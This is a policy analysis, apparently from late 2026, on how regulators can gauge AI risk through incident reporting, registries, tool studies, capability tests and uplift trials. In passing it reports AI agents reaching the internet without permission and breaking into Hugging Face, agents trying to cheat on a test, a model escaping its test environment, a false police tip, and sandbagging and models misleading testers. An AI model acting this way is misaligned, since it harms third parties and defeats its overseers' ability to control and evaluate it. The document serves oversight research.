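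The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count under the guidance's definition. The events in May, when agents inside OpenAI reached the internet without permission, would probably count too. A developer that followed the guidance could have warned the government about six weeks before the attack, if its staff had understood what they were seeing. But the guidance is voluntary, and no US federal law clearly backs its demand for immediate disclosure. Its definition also excludes most misuse, because an agent that acts on an attacker's instructions is not the primary source of the problem. The task force's wider process is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks too.

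### Deadlines that start at discovery

An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay, but California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from discovery, so a company that followed the same timeline after such an incident could have met it. The visa forms mentioned earlier date from as far back as May, about five months before Anthropic disclosed them.

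Some companies have delayed reporting incidents they already knew about. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Fischer and Presta.

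If a reporting deadline started when an incident occurred, companies could not meet it for incidents they had not noticed. A more practical rule would require companies to search their records regularly and report how thoroughly they searched. The regulator could then at least tell whether a company that reported no incidents had looked for them.

### The case for adverse-event reporting

Doctors, airlines and carmakers have reported accidents and side effects to governments for decades. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and two colleagues at Stanford University argue that the US should build a similar reporting system for AI. Their main reason is that many risks depend on where and how people use a model, so these risks may appear only after release. Other companies also adapt models in ways the original developer never tested, and can unintentionally weaken the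 safeguards.

They add that a company has less discretion when reporting an actual event than when reporting its own view of its risks. This is true once an event clearly qualifies for reporting, but the dispute over Hugging Face shows how much discretion a company still has in deciding whether an event qualifies.

RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, shows how incident reports can reveal a harm that trials miss. In trials before its approval in 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a bowel obstruction called intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. After roughly 1.5 million doses, the US reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition, and in July 1999 the health authorities recommended suspending the vaccine. Later research put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants. A trial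 of 10,000 vaccinated infants would therefore have produced only one or two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

AI models probably cause some harms of this kind. If a chatbot's advice seriously injures one user in 100,000, a pre-release test could easily miss it, but a reporting system covering hundreds of millions of users might catch it. In the vaccine case, though, doctors could recognize the illness and knew that the infant had recently been vaccinated, and the authorities could act after 15 cases, before a disaster. None of these advantages applies to a model that can help design a pathogen, since the first case may be the catastrophe and investigators may never learn which model the culprit used.

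### Under-reporting and the missing denominator

Even in medicine, most side effects go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with a fuller count of cases. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, so a regulator that knew only the number of reports would be unsure of the true number by a factor of about nine. AI reporting is much newer and less settled than drug reporting.

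It is just as important to divide incident counts by the amount of use. Suppose model A has 40 reported incidents and 100 million users, while model B has 10 incidents and 5 million users. Model A looks four times as dangerous by count, even though model B has five times as many incidents per user. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of these base rates as the first unsolved problem in their proposal, and say that policymakers would need usage statistics to interpret the reports.

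Vaccine researchers have partly solved the denominator problem with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records showing both who was vaccinated and who fell ill. The closest equivalent for AI would be to link incident reports to usage telemetry, as Stein and colleagues proposed. This would work for hosted models, at least for incidents that occur during customer use. It would not show how many people had attempted an attack.

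Aviation's main lesson concerns near misses. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report their own mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. The FAA generally does not suspend a pilot's licence over an unintentional violation reported in time. The system has collected more than two million reports, and Gailmard and colleagues credit its protections with significantly improving safety culture. Because the reports are voluntary, however, they cannot show how often a type of mistake occurs.

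AI companies have stronger reasons to keep quiet about incidents than pilots do. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew and when would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A pilot who reports a close call risks losing their licence, but a developer might risk a lawsuit, its public listing and the secrecy of its unreleased models. Protection from penalties alone may therefore not be enough to get developers to report.

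### Which events to report

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting start with a narrow set of severe events, because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, recommends widening the existing rules to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The two proposals overlap, because Gailmard and colleagues' examples of severe events include security breaches and emergent malicious behaviour, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 is also narrow, but it mostly selects events by how many people they hurt or how much they cost. Selecting them by what the model did makes more sense for early warning.

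Mandatory reporting could still produce too many reports. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and many must have done small things that nobody had told them to do. A sensible rule might require a prompt report when an agent reaches systems outside the developer's control, and only monthly totals for lesser events.

GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent carried out an attack. This would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know it was dealing with OpenAI's models. Under the recommendations, developers would have to preserve specified data, and legal protection would be tried out for companies that report early and candidly. GovAI also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, plans to fix the causes, checks that companies carry out those plans, and a way to share the lessons across the industry. The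 EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of this kind, and California did not even require a report.

These changes would probably help most with detecting propensities, because an agent that oversteps its instructions tends to do so in small ways before large ones. OpenAI's records from May and June fit this pattern. The investigations would go beyond reporting, though, since investigators would need transcripts and other company information. And if a model could help with a biological weapon but nobody had asked it to, there would be no near misses to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, similarly recommends that the state have both more complete incident information and a stronger system for evaluating models.

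### A statistic that did reveal a capability

Software vulnerabilities are an unusual case because a public count existed long before AI could affect it. Security researchers and companies record newly found flaws in shared catalogues. By mid-November 2026 they had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models.

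An outsider with no model access could infer from these figures that AI had become very good at finding flaws. The inference is fairly strong because the catalogues have a long baseline and record flaws even when they have caused no harm, and because defenders have good reason to report what they find. Few other dangerous capabilities have a harmless use that shows up so clearly in public records.

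The count is a poor guide to the danger, however. Attackers do not register the flaws they find, and the catalogues do not show which models found the listed flaws or how much help they needed. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but because the total has more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled.

The count also lags behind the capability. Finders usually keep a flaw private until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that, by VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic had known since at least April, from its own tests, what Mythos Preview could do.

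## Registries of applications and agent tools, and open-weight models

Incident reports and counts of software flaws are available only after an incident has happened or someone has found a flaw. An application registry can list an AI system as soon as somebody offers it or starts using it, so a regulator could hear of it before anything goes wrong. But the regulator mostly learns who would be affected if the system failed.

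### The EU database

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and emergency care. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the provider of a system enters most of the data, and public bodies that use the system add their own entries. Other users may register voluntarily, according to a passage of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anyone can read most of the database, but not the part for policing, migration and border control. The database does not cover AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

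Suppose a company sells software, built on a general-purpose language model, that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the company would enter the software's trade name, its purpose, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use, and a "basic and concise" description of its input data and operating logic. Each public hospital using the software would add its own name, a link to the company's entry, and summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. If the software later turned out to misjudge a symptom, the regulator would know which public hospitals to warn.

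The database has no field for the underlying model, however. The company might name the model when describing the operating logic, but if it doesn't, a regulator that learns of a flaw in the model cannot look up every system built on it. Naming the model would not reveal its dangerous capabilities either. If the company switched to a new model that could also help a novice make a pathogen, the entry would still list the same purpose, hospitals and countries. The database therefore fails the first of the three tests for replacing access, because entries for systems built on a dangerous model and a harmless one can be identical.

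Some providers can declare that a system on the high-risk list is exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed to stop registering these systems, but lawmakers rejected the idea, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did shorten the entries by removing two fields, the provider's summary of why the exemption applies and the list of countries where the system is available. An authority can still request a provider's full assessment, but it has less information for deciding which providers to ask.

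The database will also remain incomplete for years. The postponement of the main high-risk rules to December 2027 does not explicitly include the section of the Act that contains the registration duty, but providers can hardly register high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and the first appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). When the rules start, they will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Existing systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, so a public hospital that bought its software in 2026 might not appear in the database until then.

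### Filing in China and an American inventory

Since March 2022, China has required companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people to file their recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator. The public list gives little more than each algorithm's name, type, provider, product and purpose. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI with the same kind of influence have also needed a security assessment, during which officials have put questions to the models, largely on politically sensitive subjects. The Chinese system thus combines a registry with some black-box access, and officials learn about the models through that access. Companies that use a model only internally do not have to file under the generative AI rules.

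The US government has had trouble keeping an accurate list of even its own AI systems. Federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, though the requirement did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. Agencies may have improved since then. The finding concerns errors in what agencies listed, and an auditor would find it harder to count the systems they left out.

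### A list of 177,000 agent tools

A list of the tools that AI agents use can reveal more about possible harm than a list of applications, because an agent can affect the outside world only through its tools. For example, an agent can send an email only if it has an email tool or a more general tool such as a browser. Many developers publish their tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that makes one or more tools available to any compatible agent.

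*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied these tools for the UK AI Security Institute, using MCP servers collected from GitHub and from Smithery, a server registry. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed documentation and unrelated code, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. People with machine learning degrees classified samples without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

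| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Just over a third of the tools can act on outside systems, but they account for almost two-thirds of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers adopted tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Tools for programming and other IT work make up 67% of the published tools, and servers that mainly offer such tools account for 90% of downloads.

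A regulator can use such a list to track payment tools, for example. The number of servers with tools that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency. The Institute developed its monitoring with the Bank of England, which has an interest in software that moves money without a person approving each transfer. Stein suggests that financial authorities use these trends to decide which companies to interview and whose usage data to request.

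The list can also show early what ordinary users will soon have. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did so for ChatGPT. Stein argues that wide adoption of tools for guessing passwords would similarly signal early what criminals can do. That seems right for tools that criminals take from public sites, but a gang that writes its own tools has no reason to publish them.

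### What the downloads measure

Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, or about a fifth. The figures count installations, not what agents do afterwards. A company that starts 1,000 virtual machines a day and installs the same server on each would add about 30,000 downloads a month, even if its agents never called the tools. A million people using a connector already built into a chatbot might add none. Stein accepts that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. In Smithery's own usage figures, which include servers that run remotely, IT tools account for 80% of uses rather than 90%.

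The percentages for each kind of tool are also imprecise. The study treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools that edit files and one that reads them, the study counts an agent that only reads files as using nine action tools and one perception tool. The upward trend is more reliable than the 65%, as long as this bias stayed about the same over time. But Stein used descriptions from October 2025 for older servers, so the trend reflects changes in which servers people installed but not in what each server offered.

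A list of tools becomes less informative as the tools become more general. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a fairly clear risk, but an agent can use a browser tool to order groceries or to download malware. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period. Stein also expects the method to stop working if agents build their own tools as they need them. This may happen soon, since 62% of new servers in February 2026 showed signs of AI help in their first month, up from 6% in January 2025.

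The study does not record which model uses a tool or how well. A weak model that gets stuck on the first web page and a strong one that can carry out a whole intrusion may use the same browser tool. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to test the models or see logs of what the agents did. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that the data for such logs are spread across companies that do not share them, and that keeping a record of every step would cost too much. They propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with closer monitoring of the riskiest uses. A regulator could learn far more from these records than from download counts, but only about agents whose operators keep logs and are willing to hand them over.

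### Models whose developers have no logs

The study of tools covers open-weight models too, since they can use MCP tools as hosted models do. Usage telemetry covers them much less completely. An application developer that runs the model on rented servers becomes the host, as Stein and colleagues note, and may hold the only logs. A criminal who runs the model on a private computer would presumably delete any logs.

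A regulator can still see how often people download a model from public sites such as Hugging Face. But one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated system may download it thousands of times for one project. Users also pass copies to one another and publish altered versions under new names. Download counts are therefore useful mainly for choosing which models to test first.

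Cloud companies that offer open-weight models as a service can look for misuse among their own customers, much as Anthropic does. An attacker can avoid this by buying or renting enough private hardware to run the model. Victims may report an attack but often cannot tell which model was used, as Hugging Face's wrong guesses in July showed.

This blind spot can also distort the statistics for hosted models. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models in one year and the companies catch 40 of them. If half of the attackers switch to open-weight models on their own computers the next year, the companies will catch about 20. Known cases will have halved, although the number of attackers hasn't changed. A regulator might attribute the fall to better safeguards, which would be partly right if the safeguards had driven those attackers away from hosted models, but they would still be attacking.

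*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power self-spreading software that adapts its strategy from one device to the next. If criminals released such software, no AI company would have logs of what it did, so investigators would have to work from the infected machines.

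### Testing the weights directly

Open-weight models are easy to access, but telemetry on their use is missing. To find out what such a model can do, a regulator can download it, run it without its safeguards, fine-tune it and inspect its activations. The regulator needs no agreement with the developer and has no time limit. Other laboratories can repeat the tests on the same weights. Testing without safeguards is also realistic, because an attacker can remove them too.

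Outsiders have already produced evidence about open-weight models. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* cites this case in arguing that the US government should include open-weight models in its AI risk reviews.

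Even with open weights, the regulator needs skilled staff and enough computing power, which can be expensive for the largest models. The developer may not have published the training data or its internal test results. A test may miss an ability because of poor elicitation, and other people may later improve the model by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. The regulator can download the weights only once the developer has released them, and attackers can download them on the same day. If tests then reveal a dangerous capability, neither the regulator nor the developer can recall the copies. The regulator can still warn the likely victims, which may help a lot if the danger comes from a class of software flaw that they can fix. A warning may be worth much less if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator would want to test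 such a model before release, which requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power, just as it would with a closed model.

### Reporting incidents with open models and agents

Matias and Zhang's proposal, from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the computing power and money used to train them. They object that such thresholds cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. Under these criteria, a small open-weight model that can transfer money on its own might deserve more attention than a larger one that only answers questions.

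They also want incident reporting to cover every company and organization in the chain that deploys a model, because the original developer of an open-weight model cannot observe incidents involving it. For example, if a clinic's scheduling agent runs on an open-weight model and emails patients' records to the wrong people, the developer would not know, but the clinic and the company that sold it the agent could both report it. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file, setting standards for reporting and analysing incidents, and documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. These measures are sensible, especially since existing rules put most of the reporting duty on large developers.

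Their evidence for urgency is slightly weaker than it appears. They cite the Institute's study to say that half of downloaded agents can operate in unconstrained environments, but Stein counted tool downloads, not agents. Their point about missing reports does not depend on this figure.

The proposal would work best for accidents, where whoever runs the agent has logs and no criminal purpose. Someone who uses a local model to write malware will not file a report. A regulator also could not turn the reports into a rate, because nobody counts the use of local models. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimize this. If they are right, better reporting forms will not be enough, and a regulator that tests the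 weights itself will face the same problem.

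## Capability tests compared with evidence from use

In a capability test, someone tries to get dangerous results out of a model. A regulator can do this with an open-weight model by downloading it. Developers and government institutes run similar tests on closed models, often before release. For a few abilities, the dates of the first successful test and the first known harm are public, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much warning testing provided.

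### How a capability test works

The tester first chooses a task that stands in for the harm. In cybersecurity, the task may be a capture-the-flag challenge like those in ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on. Such challenges test skills in isolation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, real attacks link dozens of steps across several computers. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work its way through.

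The tester then gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a budget, usually counted in tokens. The result can depend on the size of the budget. When the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range, the model got further in longer runs, up to the limit of 100 million tokens.

The tester also has to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tests as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's classifiers passed cybersecurity tasks to that model. It also reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as writing exploits. An outsider testing Fable 5 through a customer account would have measured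 what customers could get, but would have badly underestimated what someone who stole the weights could do.

Scoring is simple in a cyber range, where the model either takes over the network or gets stuck at some step. Scoring a biology test may require experts to grade a written plan, or someone to check whether the cells in a dish are alive.

If a model passes a capability test, it has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A pass can still mislead if the task was easier than the real one. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a small budget, a poor setup or sandbagging can also cause it. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and resources reduce both kinds of error, because testers can rerun their tests and design better ones.

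### The cyber ranges of 2026

The Last Ones, one of the institute's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It completed an average of 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

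Mythos Preview at first failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. This was little evidence about its ability to attack such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network. The Decoder reported that a later version completed both ranges, succeeding on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large in favour of the later one would still occur nearly one time in five.

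The Last Ones was a fairly easy target because it had a planted route through the network, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

For its next test, the institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the main result, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the number of runs and the costs.

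| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run cut short by a technical fault | $429 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

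Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a reliable ability. A model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Both Astra models also formed and tested their own hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models, however. Their cyber safeguards were off and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they had no login credentials. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' general hacking ability, but because of the setup error, the test may overstate how easily they could break into such a network from outside.

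Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump in another outside test. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the most difficult category. But Astra also refuses more often with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that it refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that saw only the refusal rates would conclude that Astra was the less dangerous model.

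A failed test also doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, but the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they worked with hundreds of other agents, and a test of one model working alone does not measure what such a group can do.

### How much warning the tests gave

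No model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage group that used Claude Code. If models began to pass the expert challenges in April, testing gave at most about five months' warning. This comparison is loose because the espionage campaign required a different mix of skills.

The Last Ones is a closer match. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the institute published its results that month. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three months later, on July 11. The comparison is reasonable because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the harm did not come from misuse. Anthropic's published cases, which run to August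 2026, include no cyberattack by someone misusing a Mythos-class model. The known warning for deliberate misuse of those models was therefore at least four months.

Both figures could be too long, since companies have found several incidents only by searching old records. Testing can also lengthen the gap it is meant to predict. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, so a long period without misuse may show that the company acted on the tests rather than that the tests overstated the danger.

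The Astra results are too recent to compare with evidence from use. Anthropic's September 2026 report included operations from as far back as December 2025, so a case can take nine months to become public. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI published its own "Critical" cyber rating on November 17. Other governments and the public did not get the institute's results until December 1.

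The warning time can also be estimated from how soon people will be able to run an equally capable model without any company monitoring them. On The Last Ones, open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about seven months, according to The Decoder, whose headline puts the lag on cyber performance more broadly at four months. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular tested in September, between January and April 2027. The AI Security Institute warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since a 100-million-token run on a range cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

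Repeated tests also produce a trend. The institute estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time human experts take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the earlier trends. The forecasts were therefore poor, but even these could not have been made from misuse reports, because attackers do not work through a graded set of tasks with every new model.

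Harder tests take time to build. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. A test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

### Measuring how much AI helps in biology

None of the biological cases that Anthropic has published involved an attack, so there is no date of first harm to compare with the tests. What counts as passing is also less clear. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026) notes that this did not show whether a beginner could use AI to do laboratory work. To find out, researchers run uplift trials, which measure the difference in results (the uplift) between people who have AI and similar people who do not.

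*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 people could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence.

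Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The group with AI did get further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

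Beginners gain much more from AI when they work only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

The difference may be partly because AI cannot teach someone to handle cells and pipettes, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. The paper compared the AI group's chat transcripts with their laboratory notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original study recorded that 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials ordered the right ones, and that 12 people completed the task. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces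 and the right method, so 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

If better advice had brought all 60 to that point and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to current models.

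Newer evidence on beginners is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, using either the new model, Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. However, the sample was small, with one significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The data therefore support only the weaker conclusion that the developer could not detect an effect. The comparison with Kimi K3 is also more useful for judging how much Beam adds to what people can already download than for measuring how much AI helps in total.

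Developers combine such trials with other tests and expert opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of capability. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged on September 1, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

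Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The laboratory trial does not contradict this, because it studied beginners. Trained scientists, like those behind the chikungunya grant application, can spot bad advice and already know how to do the practical work.

Testing seems to have come first in biology as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial that found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025. Anthropic blocked the chikungunya application a year later. The application was not an attack, and nobody knows whether one would have followed, so that year does not measure how much warning a government would have before a real attack.

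### Why logs cannot measure uplift

The same laboratory trial shows how a company with only its logs could overestimate AI's effect. In the AI group, 53 of 77 people (69%) learned to keep a culture of cells alive, many of them after receiving step-by-step instructions from a model. In the group without AI, 42 of 76 (55%) learned to do it. The best estimate is that AI made the difference for about 14 people in every 100, and even that gap could be due to chance. Without the comparison group, an investigator who read the conversations and learned of the outcomes might conclude that AI had taught all 53 people the skill.

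A company's logs of real use are even less informative, because they rarely show whether the user succeeded. Asking users would not solve this problem. During the trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Logs show who is asking for help and what they are trying to do, which a trial cannot show because its volunteers do not intend to make a weapon. To estimate the risk, a regulator would need to know both how many people try and how much AI adds to their chances of success.

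### Abilities that users found first

In autumn 2026, members of the public used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September.

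A developer could have run the same test before release by giving the model Tomokiyo's list. Users seem to have run it first because there are so many of them and they have interests that no test designer would think to cover. The ciphers were also unusually good evidence because people had failed to solve them for years, a reader can often check a solution by seeing whether the decoded text makes sense, and anyone who solves one has good reason to announce it.

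People who discover a dangerous ability have less reason to announce it. Security researchers do report software flaws, so the public catalogues reflected AI's progress. A criminal who found that a model could plan a poisoning would keep quiet, and a well-meaning user would probably never ask it to. A regulator can use public discoveries to decide what to test next, but should not expect them to cover the worst hazards.

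### What access the results required

None of these measurements of ability required outsiders to hold the weights of a closed model.

| Result | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Queries with cyber safeguards off, before release in GPT-6.2 Astra's case |
| Laboratory trial of 153 beginners | Queries with safety classifiers off, a laboratory and volunteers |
| Reanalysis of the laboratory trial | Participants' transcripts and notebooks |
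| Historical ciphers | An ordinary account |

The most useful permission for testing dangerous abilities was to query a model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access because the tester still cannot examine the model's internals, though it is grey-box by the definitions given earlier. Testers who have only the commercial product face refusals and rate limits, and Charnock and colleagues note that these limits may leave them with too few runs for a reliable result. They also note that a malicious tester could use an unprotected model to help carry out a cyberattack, so a developer has good reason to vet testers and record what they do.

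Fine-tuning is most useful when testers suspect that prompting does not reveal everything the model can do. It can remove refusals if the developer has not supplied a version without them, and it can train a sandbagging model to succeed at the task. It also matters for models that attackers could fine-tune because the weights are public or stolen. According to The Decoder, the institute said its results may slightly underestimate open models because it had not fine-tuned them for the tests.

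For a model that stays on its developer's servers, unrestricted fine-tuning goes beyond what most attackers could do. It can also teach the model new abilities, so a model that carries out an attack after training on hundreds of worked examples may have learned the attack largely from those examples. Success after a small amount of training on related but harmless tasks is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

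### Models that recognise a test

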